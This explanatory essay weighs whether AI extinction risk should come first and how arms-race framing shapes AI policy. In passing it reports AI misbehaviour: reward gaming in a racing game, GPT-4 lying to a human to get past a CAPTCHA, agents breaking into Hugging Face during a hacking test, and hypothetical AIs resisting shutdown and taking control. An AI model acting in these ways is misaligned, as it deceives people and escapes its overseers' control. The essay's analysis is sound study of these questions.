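# Whether AI extinction risk should come before other concerns, and how arms-race framing affects AI policy

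## What exactly is in dispute?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will kill every human being. Writers on the subject usually treat it together with the possibility that people survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI. They call both existential risks, meaning risks that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. People who hold the extinction-first view think preventing these outcomes should outrank every other concern about AI, including which country or company builds it first. Many of them also object to race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between states that one side will win and the other lose. They think this framing makes catastrophe more likely, and they prefer a humanity framing, which presents advanced AI as a danger to everyone, whichever state builds it. Opponents answer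 that other harms are more pressing, or that it matters a great deal who builds advanced AI first.

Several people close to the technology have estimated the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about it, and Fortune (2026) gives his odds of an AI-driven catastrophe as 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%, as quoted on ControlAI's campaign page *Extinction from AI*. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that he thought this more than 10% likely within the next decade. The writer Newport protested against the remark in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. These estimates are personal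 judgements about different events. A catastrophe for civilisation might leave most people alive, and only Hubinger's estimate has a stated time frame.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which appears in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. ControlAI defines superintelligence more strictly than Bostrom, as a system that outperforms any human, company or nation at any task. The difference matters because humans lose every contest with ControlAI's superintelligence more or less by definition, whereas anyone using Bostrom's definition still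 has to argue that a system cleverer than each of us would also beat a government with an army and control of the power supply.

On the usual account, superintelligence would arrive through the automation of AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they help build better systems, which do that work better still, and this loop may run fast enough to be called an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. The Brookings commentary, from July 2025, found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing research even at a technician's level, but that finding is now outdated. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform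 humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals other than those its makers intended. It doesn't require malice or an inner life. In one case that Brookings describes, developers rewarded an agent for collecting points in a racing game, assuming that this would lead it to win. The agent learned to circle endlessly, collecting points without finishing the race. In another, researchers told the language model GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep machines out) by hiring a human. The model got help by claiming to be a person with impaired vision. Unlike the racing agent, which had the wrong goal, GPT-4 achieved the goal its testers gave it, but by telling a lie they had not asked for and did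 not want. Both failures did little damage because the systems had limited abilities.

Misalignment in a highly capable system might lead to loss of control. In Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paper clips draws resources away from everything else. When people try to shut it down, resisting serves its goal because a shutdown would end production, and it is much cleverer than they are. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, argues more generally that a capable system given almost any goal will form subgoals, and that survival is the most dangerous of them. This argument rests on certain assumptions, and nobody has observed anything on that scale. Loss of control is quite different from misuse, where the AI does what some person or government tells it to do and everyone else suffers. Much of the dispute is about how to weigh the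 two risks against each other.

### The thread on LessWrong

A compact statement of the extinction-first view appears on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In *evhub's Shortform*, Hubinger asked what people thought Anthropic should be doing differently. His team there at the time, Alignment Stress-Testing, looked for places where the company might be making a mistake about safety. Another user, a critic of Anthropic, replied with nine demands. Most were concrete, such as genuinely independent members for the trust that supervises the company and an end to non-disparagement agreements. The seventh asked Anthropic to take a "humanist/cosmopolitan stance" on AGI, which would rank risks from different people having different values far below complete human disempowerment or extinction. The commenter argued that worrying about other people's values seems likely to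 cause much of the extinction risk.

One explanation is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were founded largely because their founders feared that somebody else would reach AGI first and use it to impose their values on the world. On this argument, rushing to build AGI makes sense if it is a path to godlike power, but is mad if it is closer to a doomsday device that destroys most of what we value no matter who finishes it. The argument also holds that a substantial share of the futures in which humanity races into catastrophe result from the fear that other people will use AGI for ends that they endorse and we don't.

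The questioner admitted reading the original sentence differently, as an attack on work about fairness and accountability in AI. The reply was that the two readings are related. Such work tends to deal with misuse, and most ways of preventing misuse draw an organisation into zero-sum conflicts. On this view, an institution devoted to safety should concentrate on outcomes that everyone can agree are bad.

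The claim about the founders covers the motives of three companies in one sentence and offers no documents. Hubinger, in a separate comment, says that Anthropic began with an "explicitly altruistic intention" of making AI go well, while noting that he works there. That doesn't refute the claim, since a person can found a company altruistically because he distrusts his competitors. But Amodei, his sister Daniela and about fifteen colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic because they were concerned that OpenAI was putting speed ahead of safety. Fearing a careless rival is different from fearing one with alien values. Both fears may well produce the same hurry, and if so the commenter's argument about causes still holds, but "worry about values" describes the cause too narrowly.

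Other replies raised the competition between states. J Bostock accused Amodei of arguing, in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", that the US government should seek what Bostock called global hegemony through AI. In a passage on the ControlAI page, Amodei describes a coalition that would use AI to reach "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that support it, until its adversaries are better off giving up the competition. Another commenter asked evhub, more tentatively, whether Anthropic was partly responsible for a faster international race because Amodei had advocated this "entente" strategy, and wished the company would do more to seek cooperation with Chinese AI leaders.

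Not everyone in the thread agreed to set aside the question of who holds power. One contributor, who clearly takes AI takeover seriously, also worried about people with the wrong values controlling AGI. They urged Anthropic to organise itself so that no leader or small group inside it could use AGI to defeat internal rivals and take control.

### Three claims

The stance is that extinction and permanent disempowerment should come before other concerns about AI, that race framing raises the risk of those outcomes, and that policy should therefore stop using that framing. People often accept or reject these three claims together, which is a mistake because each can be right or wrong independently of the others.

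An American official could accept the ranking completely and still conclude that the surest way to prevent extinction is for the more careful country to develop advanced AI first, with a lead of some months to use for testing. She would want to race because she puts extinction first, and she would deny the claim about causes.

One can also oppose an AI arms race without ranking extinction risk above other concerns. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race to AGI: a rival overtakes you, the race sets off a war, or humans lose control of AI altogether. The first two are traditional national concerns. They could give a government enough reason to slow down even if it cared only about its own citizens and never considered the long-term future of the species.

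Someone could accept both the ranking and the claim about causes and still reject the advice to drop the arms-race frame. Rivals might keep racing after one side changes its vocabulary, and a legislature might fund safety research only when somebody presents it as a way to beat China. The advice depends on a separate premise, that dropping the frame would change what governments and companies do. If revenue sets the pace, new language may change very little.

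The LessWrong comment describes a worry among founders, while the argument about framing concerns public language, which a politician may use for reasons unrelated to that worry. Evidence that fear of rivals led people to start AI companies is therefore not yet evidence that speeches about winning make governments reckless. The ways concern over who wins might lead to disaster, including those described in formal models of racing, need separate treatment.

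### How much priority?

The word "priority" is ambiguous in this debate. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of prominent people, including the heads of leading AI companies. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". This wording allows for several priorities and does not rank them, so a signatory could consistently think that pandemics deserve more money.

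ControlAI quotes the statement accurately but introduces it as a warning that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". This is a stronger claim, because the signatories listed AI alongside nuclear war without saying that the two dangers were equally large. They also did not ask for any particular policy, whereas the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had called on laboratories to pause giant AI experiments in an open letter two months earlier.

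On a more demanding reading, preventing extinction from AI is the top priority for the next dollar or hour. Whether that is true depends on how bad the outcome would be, how much others already spend, and whether anything useful remains to be done. If AI safety has few researchers and pandemic preparedness has many, the next researcher might do the most good in AI safety even if the two risks are equally grave. The answer could change once people are working on the obvious projects. The expected-value argument, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, mostly supports this kind of priority.

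Brookings rejects the marginal claim. It accepts that existential risk must eventually be faced, but argues that policymakers and researchers should for now spend most of their time on more urgent harms because AGI is remote. The disagreement is largely about when AGI will arrive, so someone who accepted this reasoning but came to expect AGI within a few years would have to revise the conclusion or find another argument for it.

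"Overriding" priority goes further than either. It means always choosing the option with the lower extinction risk and considering other concerns only when the risks are equal. Taken literally, this would forbid a large gain in liberty or prosperity if it raised the probability of extinction by one in a billion. It would also forbid taking a more dangerous path in the AI race, even if that path led to a better winner.

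The LessWrong comment is nearer to the overriding end, but it only calls for one company to rank some AI risks very clearly below others. It doesn't compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war. The extinction-first view also ranks only concerns about AI. The 2023 statement compares AI with other global dangers but leaves open how to rank concerns within AI. Signing the statement therefore doesn't commit anyone to the extinction-first view, and people on both sides of the argument about China could sign it.

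### Which race?

The word "race" covers at least three kinds of competition, which overlap in practice. In a military arms race, states build weapons and supporting systems because their rivals are doing so, and each side's precautions look to the other like preparations for attack. An AI arms race would include cyberweapons and automated command systems. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead, and both may believe they would win a war.

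In a commercial race, companies compete for customers, investment and staff, and they would do so even if they were all in the same country. By September 2026, AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race that they could not safely slow on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. A treaty between the United States and China would not by itself remove the pressure these people describe, because much of it comes from firms a few miles apart.

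Countries also compete in innovation, by making discoveries, training engineers and putting the technology to use across the economy. This kind of race need not have a loser. A country that comes second in developing a medical technique can still treat its patients with it, and research rivals often learn from each other's publications.

Race framing tends to treat these as one contest and to imply that someone can win it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This applies the language of a weapons project to a technology that private companies are building to sell. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which combines an aim that could benefit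 everyone with one meant to hold some countries back. President Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is the simplest version of this framing.

Whether the AI race has a finishing line depends on what superintelligence would give the first state to build it. Some writers expect a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Others doubt this, including the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent adversary. ControlAI agrees that there is a finishing line but argues that no country can win by crossing it, because the only winner would be the superintelligence itself. That conclusion depends on the premise that nobody can currently control such a system, so it will not persuade a government that expects to solve the control problem before getting there.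 Without that expectation, a government has little reason to want to be first.

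## What is the case for putting extinction first?

The argument for putting extinction first has four premises: extinction would be a total and irreversible loss, AI has a more than negligible chance of causing it, people can lower that chance by acting now, and they are currently doing too little. Hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be bad. People mostly disagree about how likely it is and whether anything we do would help, and there is little good evidence on either question.

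Irreversibility matters because people usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that this method cannot work when nobody is left to learn from the failure, so the precautions have to be right the first time. He also argued that countries are likely to do too little to prevent extinction, because safety from it is a global public good. Nobody can exclude anyone else from it, and each country that pays for it captures only a small part of the benefit. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if it alone paid for a safer world, about 96% of the people it protected would live elsewhere. Future generations would also benefit, but they can't help pay for it.

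### Counting future generations

Bostrom's version of the argument builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild, and civilisation might then continue for a billion years.

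Bostrom calculated that 10<sup>16</sup> people have yet to live if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) is then worth a hundred million (10<sup>8</sup>) lives in expectation. He called 10<sup>16</sup> the conservative estimate because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them gives at least 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length.

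The sum depends on contested ethical assumptions. Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person was going to exist anyway. Many people reject that last assumption because they think we have strong reasons to save people but little or no reason to create them, however happy they would be. Bostrom notes that other moral views also condemn extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, thought we owe some loyalty to the shared project of a human future, and one might feel a duty to hand on what earlier generations left us. These views don't depend on enormous numbers of future lives, but they leave open how much we should give up to prevent extinction.

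Bostrom derived from his calculation a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and said it is not absolutely valid because there are other moral ends.

Bostrom's argument also covers more than extinction. His existential catastrophes include a future in which humanity survives and reaches the limits of technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", which he considers comparably serious. A permanent worldwide dictatorship built on AI would presumably qualify. So someone who fears that the wrong government will win the AI race and rule permanently can use the same reasoning. The argument is a case for putting permanent catastrophes ahead of temporary harms, but it offers little basis for ranking one permanent catastrophe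 above another.

### Counting only people alive now

One can make the case by counting only people alive today, using the same method governments use to decide whether to put a barrier along a road. Officials estimate what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, either by asking them or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call that figure the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use values of around $10 million.

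There are about 340 million Americans. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion. This is about 11% of a $30 trillion economy, or $10,000 per person.

This calculation is rough for several reasons. The $10 million comes from choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000, and 0.1 percentage points is ten times as large. People who have already paid a lot for safety have less money left, so they will pay less for each further reduction. Scaling the calculation in proportion up to a 100% risk gives $3.4 quadrillion, which is more than a hundred years of American output and impossible to pay. The calculation also ignores timing. If the danger is ten years away, some of these people will have died of other causes by then, and agencies normally discount later benefits. The 11% is also a one-time payment,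 measured as a share of one year's output. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out everyone who isn't American.

More importantly, it gives the value of a reduction without showing that any policy would achieve one. A government could spend $3.4 trillion on safety research that produced no results, or sign a treaty that drove the most dangerous work into secret laboratories, without achieving the 0.1-point reduction.

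If only present people count, Parfit's gap between killing 99% of people and killing everyone also disappears. A plague that kills half the population is then half as bad as extinction. This version of the argument therefore supports preventing mass death from any cause, and the cost of reducing AI risk has to be compared with the cost of preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

Shulman and Thornley do the calculation more carefully in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Because the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine. Cutting the probability of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They deliberately use figures unfavourable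 to their case, valuing each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and applying a discount rate of 7% a year as if all the benefit arrived at the end of the decade. The reduction is still worth $646 billion, and they put the cost of their measures at under $400 billion.

Very little of that money, up to $10 billion, would go on AI safety and governance. Most would go on pandemic defences, including a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. By their valuation, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. That seems a low bar, but the 0.1 points is their judgement about the whole package. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

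The Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity. He takes a 1% risk from AI as his baseline. At $10 million per life, each American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid it, which is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. How much to spend then depends on what the money achieves. Jones assumes that spending *x* leaves a risk of

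δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−α*x*</sup>

where δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α sets how fast the money works. In the baseline, money can remove half the risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. Jones's answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When he runs 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, the average is 8.1%, though a third of the runs recommend spending nothing, because the risk is too small or the money does too little.

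These figures are hard to reconcile with the value Jones himself places on a life. In his baseline, the programme lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In his March 2025 draft, Jones seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If so, the 15.8% and 8.1% figures are too high, and on his baseline assumptions the programme isn't worth its cost at all.

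His simpler argument still holds, but the answer depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk is 1%, spending a year's GDP would lower it by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000 per person. If the risk is 5%, the same spending would lower it by 1.25 points, which is worth $125,000 per person and exceeds the cost.

The case depends just as much on how well the first projects work. On Jones's baseline curve, $10 billion would lower the risk by roughly 0.0001 percentage points, less than a tenth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley's AI budget needs to break even. Neither they nor Jones measured how much spending lowers the risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Jones's curve may well understate what small programmes achieve, since the cheapest and most obvious research comes first, but that too is a guess.

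### How likely is extinction?

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish in leading AI venues. In the 2022 survey, Shulman and Thornley report, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. The 2023 survey asked its 2,778 respondents more than one question about the danger. According to Jones, the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the question, and the mean was above 10% because some respondents gave much higher figures.

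The question behind the 5% also covers futures in which people survive without power, so the figure shouldn't be read as a probability of extinction. A change of wording doubled the median, and Shulman and Thornley cite a complaint that answers to an earlier survey were implausibly sensitive to small changes in framing. Building AI systems also gives people no particular practice at forecasting what will happen to humanity. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about the size of the danger, though they are good evidence that many researchers take it seriously.

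Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for the claim in its title. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares explains why they won't campaign on job losses or AI-assisted terrorism in the hope that concern about superintelligence will follow. He argues that remedies for those problems would not stop companies from building superintelligence, and that there may not be enough time to persuade people gradually. He also says that elected officials have responded better to blunt warnings about extinction than to tactful ones.

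The usual argument for this kind of pessimism is the one behind the paper-clip thought experiment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide it into five steps: people fail to specify what they want, the AI forms subgoals such as survival, it improves its own design until it is far smarter than people, it resists correction, and it prevails over people.

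Each of the five steps could fail. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 33% likely, so Yudkowsky and Soares need every step to be close to certain. At 50% each, the conclusion is about 3% likely, which is still three times Jones's baseline. The multiplication is only illustrative, because an AI might defeat us without first redesigning itself, and a catastrophe may have other causes. People can also support precautions while accepting little of the argument. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction. In an endorsement that Soares quotes, he admits that this may be a failure of imagination and supports prudent steps against the worst case.

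In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. This is evidence that capable agents can go beyond the limits people intended and attack an outside organisation, and it makes misalignment harder to dismiss as a problem found only in video games and thought experiments.

The break-in is much weaker evidence about extinction. Agents can exceed their limits to get a test result without aiming to survive or take power, and breaking into one company is far easier than defeating governments that can cut off the electricity. The incident seems to justify only a modest increase in estimates of extinction risk, because badly contained tests would also go wrong in a world where AI never seriously threatens humanity. People who were confident that AI systems would stay within their bounds have more to reconsider.

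#### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Sceptics often attack the step at which AI improves itself. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi wrote that after sixty years of speculation about an intelligence explosion, there was still no example of one. He argued that attempts at self-improvement made small gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that human researchers had conceived every major advance in design. He added that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

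The MMLU figures are weaker evidence than he thinks, because nobody can score above 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach the top. His point about rising costs is stronger. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, AI researchers could speed up progress considerably without setting off an explosion. But his evidence stops in 2025, so it can't rule out an explosion that starts later. Rendall and colleagues suspect that one has already begun. They also report that more than half of the respondents in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would accelerate more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

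Slower progress would reduce the danger, since people would have more time to notice and correct faults. It would do less about deliberate misuse, which does not require superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such weapons could cause mass death, although killing everyone with them would be much harder.

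Doubting the pessimists' argument also doesn't easily justify a negligible estimate of the risk. Bostrom points out that when an analysis concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a sceptic calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is seriously wrong and the risk is actually 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000. On the linear sum, removing that risk would be worth about $340 billion to Americans.

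### Very important or overriding?

Reducing a danger could justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars without taking priority over every other concern. Extinction risk would take that priority only if the future could contain as many lives as Bostrom estimates, or if the probability of catastrophe were very high.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) disputes forecasts of an enormous future population, though he accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully and that more good lives are better. Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> people will live only if humanity survives for ten million centuries, and surviving this one doesn't guarantee surviving the rest. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century.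 Many people who worry about extinction put the current risk per century at 15% to 20%, and we have little influence over the risks people will face a thousand centuries from now.

If the risk of extinction stays constant at *r* per century, humanity can expect to survive another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, which is four if *r* is 20% and ninety-nine if it is 1%. With a billion lives per century, the expected number of future people is 4 billion or about 100 billion, instead of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup>. A one-off cut of *f* in this century's risk is worth *fv*/*r* lives, where *v* is the number of lives per century. At a risk of 20%, Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is therefore worth fifty lives instead of a hundred million. High overall risk thus weakens the argument, although it is usually taken to strengthen it. The more dangerous the world is, the less we gain by removing one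 danger, because something else will probably kill everyone soon.

Thorstad adds that the population may not stay large. Fertility has fallen below replacement in most rich countries. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at around 1.66 births per woman. This may be right, but it depends on today's habits lasting for many centuries. Thorstad also leaves out digital minds, which make up most of the future population in the largest estimates.

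The main reply is that the risk need not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through a dangerous period, after which it will know enough, or have spread widely enough, for the risk to fall close to zero. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and mostly sets it aside. If it is true, surviving this century secures a large part of the long future, and Bostrom's calculation is roughly right. Even if we give the billion-year future only a 1% chance, Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk is still worth about a million lives. This is a good reply to Thorstad's arithmetic, but nearly all of the value now comes from a scenario we think is 99% likely to be false.

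A general problem with always following expected value is that even a tiny chance of a large enough future outweighs any certain good. Bostrom calculates that, given a 1% chance that the future holds 10<sup>52</sup> lives, reducing extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion people for certain. Anyone asking for money could strengthen their case by describing a larger future. Nobody can tell whether a given policy raises or lowers the risk by so small an amount, and if it raises the risk, the same calculation implies that the policy does enormous expected harm.

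Ignoring very small probabilities is a flawed solution, because a large risk can consist of many small ones that each fall below the threshold. A better answer from people who put extinction first is that their case doesn't need tiny probabilities. A 5% risk is far above the risks that governments regulate every day, and a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is one chance in a thousand. But if the case relies on ordinary probabilities, it should also rely on ordinary stakes, and it then supports a large budget that other needs can still limit. Thorstad's corrections don't change the $3.4 trillion figure, because it never counted future people.

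Diminishing returns to safety spending limit the budget further. Even when Jones triples the value at stake by including a future population as large as the present one, optimal safety spending in his model is 29.5% of GDP, leaving more than two-thirds for everything else.

Diminishing returns to consumption favour caution, because people who are already comfortable gain little from being richer and lose everything if they die. In slides from November, Jones (2025) asks what one-time chance of killing everyone would be acceptable in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10%. Under a standard formula in which the value of extra consumption falls fairly slowly, the answer is 33%. If that value falls faster, the answer is 2% or less. But if AI also halved mortality by curing diseases such as cancer, even quite cautious people would accept about 25%. Dying of cancer is as much a loss to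 the person as being killed by AI, so anyone counting only present people must also count the lives that would be lost through delay.

In any case, Shulman and Thornley think governments would be wrong to give extinction risk overriding priority. A policy that gave full weight to the future Bostrom describes could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for isolated underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation. Voters would throw out a government that tried it. They argue that funding every measure that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that voters could accept it. Bostrom himself warned that people could exploit speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies and restrictions on civil liberties.

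Yudkowsky and Soares give extinction something close to overriding priority because they think the risk is so high. If building superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, it makes little difference whether future generations count or how fast returns diminish. People have to be alive to enjoy nearly everything else they want from AI, and a country would gain nothing by building superintelligence first. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can't rely on this argument and still has to weigh the downsides of each reduction in risk, including the consequences of letting a rival build superintelligence first.

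## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from harms AI does now?

Some people who accept that AI might end humanity still think the subject gets too much attention. AI systems already make biased decisions, spread falsehoods and help authoritarian governments watch their citizens. The distraction objection is that talk of extinction makes it harder to deal with harms like these. Some critics say it takes up public attention, some that it takes up money and political time, and some that it serves the companies building AI. Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support the others.

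The objection grew out of a quarrel between two groups of researchers. AI ethics researchers mostly study bias, inequality and the treatment of workers. AI alignment researchers try to make capable systems do what their makers intend, many because they fear extinction. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause made the conflict public. Ethics researchers complained that the other side belittled their expertise and was better at getting its people into government. They also said that companies now investing heavily in alignment had fired people for raising ethical problems. Alignment researchers complained of being called alarmist and pseudo-religious, and thought that working only on bias might be pointless while a much larger danger went unaddressed.

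The essay presents these camps as caricatures that don't fit many people well. Both sides blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for much of the trouble. They disagree mainly about how likely AI is to escape human control. Whether talk of extinction is a distraction depends partly on that likelihood, since a likely disaster would deserve attention.

### The critics' argument

In a reply to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could foresee. They added that signatories who expected it soon should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. They also argued that AI was already doing harm, and that a reckless or malicious person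 with AI's help could cause any given disaster long before a rogue system could. Like Brookings' case for dealing with urgent harms first, this argument depends on superintelligence being far off.

In the Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (three Montreal researchers and a Google vice president) explain how talk of extinction might draw attention away from AI's current harms. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to concentrate on one subject. The essay compares rogue AI to an asteroid strike, a known existential risk on which the world spends relatively little because other problems are more pressing. The writers don't want research on AI extinction risk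 to stop, and object only to ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

People have limited attention, so talk of extinction must displace something, but that could be news unrelated to AI rather than concern about biased software. Talk of extinction could also make people curious about AI in general, and so more aware of its other harms. Evidence is needed to tell which of these effects occurs.

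### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the effect on 10,800 individuals. The samples, drawn from a survey panel and balanced for ideology and gender, were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items from real news in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what the stories were about.

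The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points in February, though concern about those harms should have fallen if fear of catastrophe crowded it out. The 0.12-point rise in June was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

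In one contrary result, from May, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after the same correction. In the larger June experiment, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher. Judging by its p-value, the June estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so an effect as large as May's looks unlikely, at least among Americans. Overall, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

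The experiments don't settle whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, so the LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". They measured what people thought after reading five headlines once. Extinction had been in the news for about a year by then, so many people in the control group had presumably already heard about it, and the results can't show what that coverage did. The rating scales also let people worry a great deal about everything, whereas a legislator has to decide which bill to take up first. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the result counts against the idea that such talk simply distracts individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulation.

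### Money and political time

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, makes the argument about resources. It accepts that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory help each other, but argues that this fails when funders rely on calculations like Bostrom's, because no present harm can match the result. The objection has less force against the case that counts only people alive now.

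They argue that such calculations influence funding, and cite the $336 million that they say the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. Their source, a LessWrong post titled *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, gives that figure as the foundation's total for AI safety since 2017. The total was about 12% of the $2.8 billion the foundation had given away, and it included support for the forecasting group Epoch AI and for people changing careers. In 2023 the foundation spent about $46 million on AI safety. Other donors have also given large sums. The Future of Life Institute, which works on several global dangers, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021.

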